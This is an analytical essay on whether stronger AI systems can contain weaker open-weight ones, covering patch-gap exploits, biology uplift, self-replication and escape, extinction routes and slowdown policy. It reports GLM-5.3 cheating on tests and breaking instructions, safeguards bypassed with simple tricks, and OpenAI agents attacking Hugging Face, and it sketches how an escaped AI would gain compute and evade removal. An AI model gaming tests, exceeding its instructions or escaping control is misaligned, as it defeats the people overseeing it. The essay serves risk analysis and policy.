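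Some harms take a fixed level of capability to cause, however strong the defenders are. Stronger systems can't hold weaker ones in check if such a harm can cause extinction before anyone can respond. They also can't if it lets a weak system blackmail everyone permanently, or cripples the defenders so badly that the weak system can win the conflict that follows. A pandemic might cripple the defenders without killing everybody, because frontier systems run in data centres, which need electricity, spare parts and people to maintain them.

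Defenders can remove some of these possibilities without having the strongest AI, for example by checking orders for synthetic DNA or keeping essential machinery off the internet. But a lead in general capability, however large, doesn't guarantee that they have blocked every route that could lead to catastrophe on its own. Premise 5 is therefore reasonable for open struggles for power, under conditions that people would have to create, but it can't be relied on for every catastrophe that a weaker system could cause.

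## What lagging systems could do in cyber attack, biology and independent operation

Researchers can test an AI system's cyber skills by having it attack a private copy of real software. They can't release a real pathogen, or let an AI system loose on the internet to see whether it survives, so the evidence on biology and independent operation comes from safer substitute tests and is harder to interpret.

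### Cyber attack

When a software company repairs a security flaw, the repair takes time to reach people's computers. This delay, called the *patch gap*, is a particular problem for the Firefox browser because its maker, Mozilla, publishes the source code, so anyone can read a repair before the updated browser comes out. According to KIberblick's *Offenes Modell macht Patches zu Exploits* (2026), Mozilla presents these repairs as ordinary improvements and gives no details of the flaws.

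Ament, Edelman and Barry (2026), in *AI can turn public security fixes into working exploits*, tested whether an open-weight model could take advantage of the delay. They and their colleagues at Epoch AI gave GLM-5.3, which Z.ai had released in August, only what was public when each version of Firefox appeared. It had to build a web page that would read a file from the computer of anyone who opened it. GLM-5.3 succeeded against all six versions released between 17 September and 26 October, for about $1,000 in compute each. The fastest success took 12 of the 48 hours allowed. A criminal with such a page could steal saved passwords from any of Firefox's 200 million users who visited it.

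The $1,000 excludes preparation. Ament and colleagues spent more than $100,000 on Firefox in total, including building a realistic test environment. They spent about as much on Google's Chrome and never broke into it, though they warn that better prompts or a stronger open model might succeed. Once the preparation is done, attacking a new version of Firefox every week for a year would cost about $52,000, which an organised criminal group could afford. No provider's safeguards stopped the work.

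These results show how defenders can lose their lead. A frontier model may find a flaw months before an open-weight model could. But once Mozilla publishes the fix, attackers no longer have to find the flaw themselves. They only have to understand the fix and build an attack before users install the update. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* estimates a lead of six to seven months in cyber skill, but once the fix is public, that lead protects users for only a few days.

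Firefox and Chrome now release updates every week. If Mozilla published fixes evenly through the week and every user updated immediately, 93 per cent of fixes would be public for more than 12 hours before users got them, and 71 per cent for more than 48 hours. In practice the delay is longer, because fixes go through testing and people put off updates. Windows updates typically take seven days to reach 90 per cent of an organisation's devices, according to SecurityWeek. In Anthropic's tests, Claude Mythos Preview took at most 18 hours to turn eight Windows fixes into working attacks, although a real campaign would take further work.

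The attacks on the most recent Firefox versions also used a second, unpublished flaw. Mozilla fixed it on 27 October, after Ament and colleagues reported it. By then Mozilla had been searching its code with frontier models for months. This is evidence against the hope that weaker systems will mostly find flaws that stronger ones have already found.

Other tests of GLM-5.3 suggest that it is better at building single attacks than at carrying out long operations. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that it produced complete working attacks in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. A smaller version of the model built an attack on Chrome from flaws that were already public, which cost $20.40 and took 20 minutes of a person's attention. But according to *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way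 to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026), GLM-5.3 completed only 3 of 13 multistage attacks in tests by the security company Irregular, though this was Irregular's best result so far for an open-weight model.

Z.ai released GLM-5.3 with weak safeguards. *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026) reports that simple tricks got past them between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in Anthropic's tests. Anthropic competes with Z.ai, but Ament and colleagues had a similar experience. Attackers have also begun to use open systems. According to Axios's *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026), researchers at the security company Dream found that open-source AI agents were used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government.

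### What defenders have gained

Defenders have made large gains from the same technology. Anthropic gave selected organisations early access to Mythos Preview through Project Glasswing, and they found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities in critical software. Firefox 150 fixed 271 flaws that the model had found, according to Firefox's chief technology officer, Bobby Holley, quoted in Willison (2026). Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs in April 2026, about as many as in the previous 14 months, according to CryptoSlate's *Firefox finds 20 year old bug and patches 14 months of fixes*. Z.ai says its GLM models have found more than 2,400 flaws, so lagging systems can help defenders too.

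Mozilla expects the balance to move towards defence. Mozilla's *The zero-days are numbered* argues that attackers used to benefit from flaws that people could find but machines couldn't, because an attacker could spend months of expert work to find just one. If machines can find all such flaws cheaply, defenders can find and repair them first. The security expert Bruce Schneier agrees, provided defenders can repair the flaws and get the updates to users quickly (Schneier (2026), in *Claude Mythos Has Found 271 Zero-Days in Firefox*). GLM-5.3's success against Firefox shows how important that condition is.

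It is also unclear how soon flaws will become scarce. In November 2026, OpenAI said its restricted model GPT-6 Cyber had found 81 previously unknown vulnerabilities in Firefox, even though several generations of frontier models had already searched the same code. OpenAI sent Mozilla suggested repairs, according to EconoTimes' *GPT-6 Cyber Identified 81 Previously Unknown Firefox Vulnerabilities, OpenAI Says* (2026). In Linux, which runs many of the world's servers, the model built working attacks for 948 vulnerabilities, 588 of them previously unknown, according to Clubic's *OpenAI lance GPT-6 Cyber pour traquer les failles et tester leur exploitation*. OpenAI had sent the Linux maintainers reports and proposed repairs for 304 critical flaws and was still working on the others. Finding flaws has become so fast that repairing them may now take longer.

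Mozilla has responded by shortening the delay, with a faster release cycle that began in September (Braun and Kerschbaumer, 2026, *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*). It also plans to spread out related repairs, so that an attacker who works out one flaw has fewer clues to the next (Thomas, *Firefox : pourquoi Mozilla veut éviter de publier certains correctifs en même temps*). A software maker can do both without an AI model stronger than the attacker's.

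The harm in these browser tests is theft, which is serious but recoverable. Attacks on electricity or water could kill many people. The industrial security company Dragos tested OpenAI's most permissive models on a simulated power station, and the models found two previously unknown flaws in the station's engineering software. A long blackout across several countries would be a catastrophe, but engineers could eventually replace the equipment and restore power. A cyber attack is more likely to contribute to an existential catastrophe indirectly, for example if an attacker steals a frontier model or enough computers to run a very large number of AI copies. The attacker would then have to keep what it had stolen while stronger systems tried to take it back.

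### Biology

Making a biological weapon involves manual laboratory work, which is hard to learn from text. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) tested how much AI helps beginners with such work. The researchers recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates, for eight weeks in the summer of 2025. The participants attempted five tasks that together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence. The researchers randomly assigned them to use either the internet alone or the internet and the best models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the models' safety filters switched off.

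Of the 77 people with AI, 4 completed the three core tasks (5.2 per cent), and of the 76 without it, 5 did (6.6 per cent). The difference could easily be due to chance. People with AI did somewhat better at growing cells, where 69 per cent succeeded against 55 per cent, and they succeeded about six days sooner. They got further through 21 of the 22 tracked steps. But the models often suggested the wrong sequences and materials for assembling DNA. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model.

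The trial could have missed a real benefit from AI. The researchers had expected about 19 per cent of the internet group and 40 per cent of the AI group to finish the core tasks, but so few people finished in either group that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A later analysis that pooled all the tasks estimated that AI makes success at a typical task 1.4 times as likely, with a 95 per cent range of 0.74 to 2.62. A modest benefit is therefore the most likely interpretation, but the data can't rule out no benefit or slight harm.

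The trial was also easier than a real attempt in some ways, because the organisers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and didn't ask anyone to combine the steps into a complete project. It was harder in other ways. Participants could work only four hours a day and had no expert to ask, and two-fifths of those with AI never showed a model a picture of their work. A determined group could spend years on a real attempt and recruit a trained biologist.

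The usual criticism of the trial, that its models are now out of date, makes it more relevant to lagging systems. Participants could use OpenAI's o3, among other models, and by February 2026 an open model small enough to run on a gaming computer scored similarly on general ability. The trial therefore roughly indicates how much a private, unmonitored model could help a novice in early 2026. But general scores don't measure laboratory knowledge, and the best open models are now well ahead of o3.

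A modest benefit per person could still matter if many people try. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 1,000 people each have a 1 in 1,000 chance of succeeding without AI, so the expected number of successes is 1. If AI makes each attempt 1.4 times as likely to succeed and leads three times as many people to try, the expected number rises to 4.2. The trial measured only the effect on the success rate.

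### The thresholds for biological risk

Anthropic assesses its models against two thresholds for chemical and biological risk. CB-1 covers help with existing kinds of weapon, and CB-2 covers help with new kinds. In 2026, Anthropic treated CB-1 as reached and judged that CB-2 had not been. Treating a threshold as reached is a decision about precautions and doesn't prove that a novice with the model could make a weapon. But if followers stay six to eight months behind in biology as well, open-weight models will match the models covered by these precautions within a year, and they will lack lasting safeguards.

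There is much less public evidence on open-weight models in biology than in cyber security. Moonshot's published tests of Kimi K3 did not cover biology, but some Chinese developers do test for biological risks. The Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory's *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) includes biological and chemical risks among its seven areas, and sets "yellow lines" as early warnings and "red lines" for intolerable risks. But nobody has repeated the laboratory trial with an open model from 2026, and written tests may exaggerate how much a model helps a beginner with practical work.

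Some invented figures show how much faster vaccine design could help. Suppose an outbreak starts with 100 infected people and doubles every five days, unchecked. Designing a vaccine takes 30 days, and testing, making and delivering it takes another 100. By then, about 6.7 billion people would have been infected. If AI cut the design time to one day, the vaccine would arrive after about 120 million infections. That would prevent most of the infections, but the outbreak could still be one of the worst disasters in history.

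Real outbreaks slow down as people stay at home, so those totals are too high. In the same example, detecting the outbreak ten days sooner would cut infections from 120 million to 30 million. Frontier AI could help recognise an unusual disease in hospital records, but hospitals would have to share the records and governments would have to act on the warning.

### Independent operation

An AI system that escaped human control would have to obtain computers, copy itself onto them, pay for them or keep their owners from noticing, and recover when somebody shut down a copy. The UK's AISI has tested AI systems in controlled settings on skills like these, which are components of self-replication. The success rate rose from under 5 per cent to over 60 per cent in two years.

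Tests of separate skills are best understood as an early warning, because a system with a high average score may still be unable to do the whole job. If survival required five steps, a system with a 60 per cent chance at each would complete all five about 8 per cent of the time, and one with a 90 per cent chance at each would do so about 59 per cent of the time. A real system could improve its chances by retrying some steps, but on the open internet it would also face fraud checks and people looking for it.

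Lagging systems with open weights have one advantage in operating independently. A closed frontier model has to get its weights out of a guarded data centre before it can copy itself elsewhere, but an open-weight model can download its weights from a public source. A careless owner could also start the model on a rented server and tell it to support itself. If defenders found and deleted every running copy, someone could start it again from the published file.

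Computing power is a more lasting obstacle. Running one copy of one of the largest open models would take a server with eight chips. At $2 an hour per chip, a low price for the newest hardware, that would cost about $140,000 a year. The system would have to earn the money, steal it or break into other people's servers. A small model that fits on a home computer could hide on far more machines, but would be less able to plan, persuade people or defend itself.

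The 2026 International AI Safety Report, an expert review, concluded that today's systems can't cause humanity to lose control, according to Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026). AI would have to become much better at planning over long periods, hiding its actions, evading oversight, gaining access to real-world systems and resisting shutdown. Lagging systems are weakest at long tasks, so most of them are probably further from that point than frontier systems. But a lagging system that ignores limits while trying to finish a task could become hard to stop without aiming for independence or survival. Pogorelec reports that GLM-5.3 broke its instructions in some of Irregular's tests.

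Stronger systems are more likely to stop an escaped AI than a released pathogen, because the AI has to keep acting. Each payment, login and break-in gives cloud companies, banks and security teams another chance to notice it. Frontier models could compare those traces across millions of accounts, and repairing vulnerable servers would leave the escaped system fewer machines to move to.

Defenders would still have to remove copies faster than the system made them. If the copies doubled every month, defenders would have to remove more than half after each doubling to reduce their number. Starting from 1,000 copies, removing 60 per cent each month would leave about 69 after a year, while removing only 40 per cent would let the number grow to about 8,900. Defenders would also have to recognise what they were dealing with, which OpenAI was slow to do after its own agents attacked Hugging Face.

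An escaped system that made money from fraud would be a serious nuisance even if it never grew much. To become an existential threat, it would have to expand until people could no longer remove it and then gain lasting power over them. Stronger systems could oppose it at every stage, so premise 5 is more convincing here than in biology. The premise is much less convincing if cloud companies don't look for escaped systems or some governments protect such systems.

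### From catastrophe to extinction

RAND, an American research organisation, studied in 2025 whether AI could cause human extinction. Michael Vermeer, who led the project, describes the results in *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* in Scientific American. He and two colleagues hypothesised that nobody could describe a scenario in which AI was conclusively an extinction threat. They asked only whether an AI system could kill everyone if it tried, and looked at nuclear war, disease and climate change.

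| Route | RAND team's judgement | What would limit it |
|---|---|---|
| Firing all of the world's 12,000 or more nuclear warheads | Probably not extinction | People are too numerous and too widely spread |
| A combination of engineered pathogens | Plausible | Some communities would isolate themselves |
| Faster warming from carbon dioxide | Not extinction | People could move towards the poles |
| Mass release of much stronger greenhouse gases | Possible | Somebody would have to produce several hundred million tonnes without being stopped |

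Even a pathogen that killed 99.99 per cent of people would leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer thinks a few thousand survivors could eventually revive the species. The team concluded that an AI system could cause extinction only if it had four things: the aim of doing so, control of the necessary physical systems, the ability to persuade people to help while hiding what it was doing, and the ability to keep operating after society collapsed. It also concluded that none of its scenarios could happen by accident, although developers might unintentionally create an AI that had all four.

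These requirements partly support premise 5. Releasing one pathogen may take only a fixed level of skill, but finding isolated communities afterwards, or running huge chemical plants in secret, takes sustained effort that others can interrupt. A lagging system would have to hide from stronger systems as well as from people. It would also have to maintain its own computers and electricity supply after killing the workers who look after them, which no present system can do.

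The study is less reassuring about people who use AI. Someone who wants everyone to die would do the physical work, provide some of the access and not care about surviving, so the AI would only have to supply the missing scientific skill. Few people want this, but all of them can get an open-weight model. They would still have to reach every isolated community, which is much harder than making one dangerous pathogen.

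Weapons of known kinds, which CB-1 covers, could kill enormous numbers of people, but the route to extinction that the RAND team finds plausible involves pathogens designed for almost total lethality, which is closer to what CB-2 covers. The first system able to help design such pathogens will probably belong to a frontier developer. Later developers would add to the danger when their systems reached the same level, particularly if they released the weights before anyone had protection against the new pathogens.

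One objection to the study is that three researchers can't anticipate every method a superintelligent system might find. This is a reasonable concern about frontier systems, but it applies less to lagging ones, because stronger systems would normally discover a new method earlier and could warn people about it. The warning would help only if a defence is possible and people have time to build it.

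The RAND team also deliberately set aside outcomes short of extinction. Several thousand survivors might revive the species without ever rebuilding a civilisation, and Bostrom would count that as an existential catastrophe too. An AI system could also take permanent control without killing everyone or reaching the last isolated village, and could even rely on living people to run its power stations. But it would have to keep its power indefinitely against every stronger system that people still controlled, so a lagging system is unlikely to succeed unless those systems have failed, changed sides or stopped running.

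## What the time between leaders and followers can be used for

Premise 4 is that people control the leading systems and use them to defend everyone else. The second half is about what people will do with a lead. Suppose a company finds that its newest model can break into power stations, and other developers need eight months to catch up. The delay protects the power stations only if somebody improves their security before the other developers catch up.

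The *adaptation window* is the time between the discovery of a dangerous capability at the frontier and its wide availability. Helen Toner, an AI policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, calls it an "adaptation buffer" in her 2025 essay *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*. Heim and Pilz call it the "critical period" in *What Increasing Compute Efficiency Means for the Proliferation of Dangerous Capabilities*.

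### From discovery to installed defence

The leader first has to notice the capability. Toner praises AI companies for testing how much their models help people make biological weapons, because a clear forecast of a coming capability opens the window earlier. She thinks the window for models that help novices make known pathogens was already open in 2025.

The leader then has to warn people who can act. Heim and Pilz want governments to set up formal arrangements for sharing this information, but governments may still respond slowly. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who takes a day to say hello.

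The time before followers catch up can be used to test the frontier model, warn governments, and build and install a defence. A frontier developer can test its own model and help design the defence, but everyone at risk has to install it, including thousands of hospitals, water companies and banks, often with few technical staff. If testing takes one month of an eight-month window, warning governments takes another and building the defence takes four, they have two months left to install it.

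Protective measures can work at several points in an attack. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a criminal who uses AI to write emails that trick a company's staff into giving away access to its systems. The company can make its employees' contact details harder to find, so fewer attacks begin (*avoidance*). It can train staff to recognise the emails and limit who can open sensitive files, so fewer attacks succeed (*defence*). It can keep false documents on its servers, so a successful thief gains less (*remedy*).

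Suggested remedies for attacks on electricity or water include spare capacity and plans for rapid repair. These help whichever flaw the attacker uses, so they are especially valuable when the time between leaders and followers is too short to find every flaw.

### How long real defences take

In the 2026 tests, open models were 4 to 10 months behind the frontier, depending on the test. The lag may be longer for a big jump such as Mythos Preview, which followers might need up to 11 months to match.

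Software repairs fit into a window of this length, at least on computers that people update regularly.

Vaccines take longer. Britain authorised the first Covid-19 vaccine to complete large trials almost eleven months after Chinese scientists published the virus's genetic sequence in January 2020. At the end of 2021, about two-fifths of the world's people had not had a dose. Scientists also can't make a vaccine against a specific pathogen until they know what it is, and they may not find out until an attacker releases it.

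Measures that work against many pathogens are therefore a better use of a biological adaptation window. Toner's examples include broad-spectrum antiviral drugs, the capacity to scale up vaccine production quickly, stocks of protective equipment and better disease monitoring. She says she isn't an expert in biosecurity and offers the list only as a sketch.

Toner also recommends screening orders for synthetic DNA, but the politics can take longer than the technical work. In October 2023, President Biden ordered American screening rules that were to apply to buyers with federal research money from April 2025, eighteen months later. President Trump revoked Biden's order before then. A window of 4 to 10 months is too short for such a process unless it starts well before a frontier model has the dangerous capability.

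### Building resilience

Toner's case for resilience rests on distinguishing two policy goals. A *frontier target* covers the most advanced systems at any time, which need huge computing clusters that governments can find. A *fixed-capability target* covers any system with a given ability, such as helping a novice to engineer smallpox, and the cost of building such a system keeps falling.

She imagines a world in which the amount of uranium needed for a small nuclear bomb keeps shrinking. Inspectors could start by watching large enrichment plants, but eventually they would have to watch anyone with enough land, because soil contains traces of uranium. A policy of denying everyone a given level of AI capability would likewise become more invasive and less effective every year.

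Bernardi and colleagues make a similar argument, citing an estimate that 29 organisations had trained 56 models with more compute than GPT-3 by 2024. They add that restrictions on a model also block its good uses. A model without knowledge of virology is less useful to a terrorist, but also to a student or a scientist working on a cure.

The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* stresses the political burden of restrictions. Even nuclear nonproliferation has required an international inspectorate, a treaty, decades of diplomacy and sometimes military confrontation, and it has been somewhat enforceable only because bombs need enriched uranium. Model weights are much easier to copy and hide than enriched uranium.

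Toner herself raises the main objection to relying on resilience, which is that society may not adapt fast enough. If several new threats arrive within a few years, along with economic disruption and possible loss of control over superintelligent systems, she doesn't "particularly like our chances". Someone might also discover a technique that suddenly makes models already in circulation much better at hacking, leaving no time to prepare. A country's preparedness is also hard to judge, although *Societal Capacity Assessment Framework* (2025) proposes a way to measure it.

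Toner limits her argument to people who misuse AI. She is much less hopeful that humanity can adapt to machines more capable than people, because it has never faced that problem. Resilience is therefore more useful against catastrophes that people could cause with the help of lagging systems than against a permanent loss of control.

### Giving defenders early access

Developers can also let defenders use a new model before anyone else. This is the most direct way to use a lead for protection. Mythos Preview and GPT-6 Cyber have found many software flaws, which shows that it can work. Holding a model back from everyone else also delays distillation.

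The benefit depends on whom the developer gives access to and what they do next. A small hospital without access gains only when its suppliers repair their products and it installs the updates. Toner therefore treats frontier models as one part of using the time well, alongside measures that need no AI. One of her readers commented that defenders need to prepare in advance to use the models well.

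Restricted release also weakens the developer's competitive position. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* reports that Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had held Mythos back from February to June, and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by doing so. A company under more financial pressure might not wait four months.

### Restricting the spread

Other policies aim to lengthen the gap between leaders and followers. Of these, controls on chip exports have the strongest quantitative support. ChinaTalk's *If US AI slows down, what happens to Chinese AI?*, published in December 2026, cites an estimate by the think tank IFP that the leading American laboratories have about 16 times as much compute as their Chinese rivals. Based on past trends, that should put them about 13 months ahead. IFP also estimates that the Chinese companies recover about half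 of that lead through distillation.

Anthropic called for tighter export controls in July 2026, as Seth (2026) reported in *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*. Smuggling and rented foreign computers weaken such controls, and Toner adds that they cannot stop someone who puts eight chips in a basement. The controls can delay the next company that tries to build a frontier system, but they do little once a capable model is available to download.

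Better security keeps followers from catching up early by stealing models. Anthropic has set up restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and says it has fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. Amodei said AI was uncovering problems on this scale across the industry, according to Mathur in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The total doesn't show how serious the problems were, but it suggests that frontier developers had plenty left to fix.

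Anthropic and OpenAI also hide their models' full reasoning to make distillation harder. ChinaTalk reports that, according to Anthropic's early evidence, this has cut the data that distillers collect by 90 to 99 per cent. OpenAI says its testers' success rate at recovering hidden reasoning fell from 54 per cent to under 1 per cent. But a customer who uses a model to write software still sees the code and the steps the model takes, and can train another model on them. Anthropic expects attackers to find ways round the new protections.

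Limits on open release would delay one of the quickest routes to wide availability. Toner supports a modest version, in which developers keep the newest models private and equivalent open models follow months or years later. The main difficulty is that one country's rules don't bind developers elsewhere, and Bernardi and colleagues expect some governments to remain permissive even if others require safeguards.

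### An international halt

MIRI's Technical Governance Team wants governments to stop the race altogether. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2026) proposes a ban on research that brings superintelligence closer or makes the agreement harder to verify. Several forms of inspection would back up the ban, which would last until development could proceed safely.

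MIRI's *Summary* (2026) presents the race as a coordination problem, because nobody gains from building a superhuman machine that goes rogue. If everyone obeyed an agreement, it would restrain both leaders and followers.

Scher and colleagues concede that the political will for such an agreement doesn't exist yet. They think their proposal would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it today, but advances in AI could make it less effective. *The Closing Window*, also from the MIRI Technical Governance Team, describes how governments could lose the ability to slow or stop advanced AI.

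### Why a cap on compute wears out

An earlier draft treaty, *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap*, relied mainly on banning the development of any system above an agreed amount of compute. A cap like this has to fall over time, because better methods let developers reach the same capability with fewer operations. If the compute needed for a capability falls by a factor of k every year, the cap must fall tenfold every

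t = 12 · ln(10) / ln(k)

months to keep blocking it. The table applies this to a capability that takes 10²⁶ operations today, using low, middle and high estimates of algorithmic progress. The last column assumes a gaming card that performs 10¹⁴ operations a second.

| Yearly fall in compute needed | Months before the cap must fall tenfold | Operations needed after three years | Years until one gaming card could do the training in a year |
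|---|---|---|---|
| 3 times | 25 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.4 |
| 16 times | 10 | 2.4 × 10²² | 3.7 |
| 60 times | 7 | 4.6 × 10²⁰ | 2.5 |

The last column is probably too pessimistic. Nobody has observed the faster rates for long, some improvements work only at large scale, and one gaming card has too little memory to train a large model. But a government would lose control long before training reached home computers. If the computation needed fell 16-fold each year, training a model with the same capability would take under 4 × 10²³ operations after two years, fewer than the Allen Institute used for OLMo 2 13B. Inspectors would then have to watch universities and nonprofits as well as a few giant companies.

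A compute cap measured in operations doesn't have to fall when chips get cheaper, but cheaper chips make it easier to exceed the cap in secret.

Banning research would slow this erosion. If a ban reduced the yearly fall from 16-fold to twofold, governments would have to cut the cap tenfold every 40 months instead of every 10. The cap might also slow it, because developers could no longer test new ideas in the largest training runs. However, a research ban would be harder to enforce than the cap, because inspectors can find a data centre more easily than a few researchers with a promising idea.

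Bernardi and colleagues suggest that rules for whichever systems are leading at the time may stay practical for longer than rules for a fixed level of capability. This doesn't help a cap meant to prevent superintelligence, because superintelligence is a fixed level of capability, and each improvement in methods brings it closer to being possible under the cap.

### What slowing down costs a leader

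A leader that slows down on its own gains time for safety work but lets its followers come closer. The effect on the adaptation window depends on what the leader delays.

Suppose a leader would reach a dangerous capability in January and a follower would reach it in July, leaving a window of six months. If the leader starts training six weeks late and the follower keeps to its schedule, the window shrinks to four and a half months. If the follower makes progress only by copying the leader, it also finishes six weeks late, and the window stays at six months. If the leader instead finishes on time, gives the model to defenders and delays the general release by six weeks, a follower that only copies still finishes six weeks late, and the window grows to seven and a half months.

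Real followers are somewhere in between. ChinaTalk compares Chinese laboratories to cyclists who save energy by riding close behind the leader. The laboratories can copy answers and methods from the leaders, and can buy training data after it gets cheaper. ChinaTalk estimates that they are six to seven months behind and would be 13 to 14 months behind without this help.

Losing some compute would also shorten the American lead only modestly. If a 16-fold advantage in compute is worth 13 months, each doubling is worth a little over three, so American companies that gave up half their compute would lose about three months of their lead. ChinaTalk concludes that limits on compute or on automated research would shorten the United States' lead but probably not eliminate it. Delaying releases might not shorten it at all. These estimates depend on scarce evidence about how much distillation helps.

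A company acting alone has less room to slow down. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Amodei as saying that American frontier companies "are rarely more than a few months apart". A six-week delay uses up almost half of a three-month lead over an American rival, but only about a sixth of a nine-month lead over China. So a company's most immediate reason not to slow down is competition from other American companies, which may help explain why the leaders weakened their pledges to pause alone.

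### Pacing the frontier

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (September 2026) proposed a way out of the dilemma. He argued for slowing down because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's agents had attacked Hugging Face. He feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm of agents could take over the whole internet with a network of hijacked computers.

He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because researchers could not have learned much about the dangers from models that weak. With current models, an extra year or two of safety research before AI reaches critical capabilities could greatly reduce the risk. He proposed three steps: independent evaluators working inside each company, common limits agreed by companies in democratic countries, and as much coordination with authoritarian governments as possible.

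According to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder's 3 steps to pace AI development*, he also opposed any slowdown that would let China overtake the US, and wanted tighter chip controls and better protection against theft and distillation. This combination protects the American lead but may make the third step harder to achieve. Alberto reports in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind supported the plan, while President Trump rejected it. The Global Times called the plan an attempt to curb China's AI development. Even so, the White House later set up a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents.

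In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) announced that Anthropic, without waiting for other developers, had delayed the start of training for its next generation of models from November to January. It would wait longer if its security and safety work wasn't ready. He still called a complete halt "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build powerful AI first.

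Constantin reports that Anthropic also stopped releasing new frontier models to the public until its filters against misuse improved, and was moving more than 100 additional staff to safety and security work. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic won't use that model for research meant to make later models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* notes that this period is much shorter than the 60 to 90 days Amodei wants the law to require.

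Some critics doubt that a company should set its own pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that Anthropic was winning the race and preparing to sell shares to the public when Amodei proposed slowing down. The blog Tech Trenches objects that outsiders can't check when training would have started without a delay or when it does start, and that Anthropic kept releasing products that autumn. It accepts that some delay was probably real, since Anthropic had also disclosed one to investors in October, in a document where false statements carry legal risks.

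Independent evaluators could settle such doubts if they had enough access. But Zvi says in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that the companies have not provided the full employee-like access they promised, partly to protect trade secrets.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, thinks the plan is far too weak. He had earlier compared AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, where the only safe choice is to stop. He now says Amodei is offering to slow from 90 to 85 kilometres an hour. He supposes, for the sake of argument, that six more generations of models follow once AI systems begin improving themselves in earnest. A 14-day wait before each would add up to only 12 weeks.

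Waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to 12 to 18 months, which overlaps with the extra year or two that Amodei wants. The real delay would be shorter, because people and older models could continue the research during each wait. A company that waited alone would fall behind its rivals, so Amodei is asking Congress to impose the waits on all of them. The day before he published his proposal, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for the latest advance in its Gemini models.
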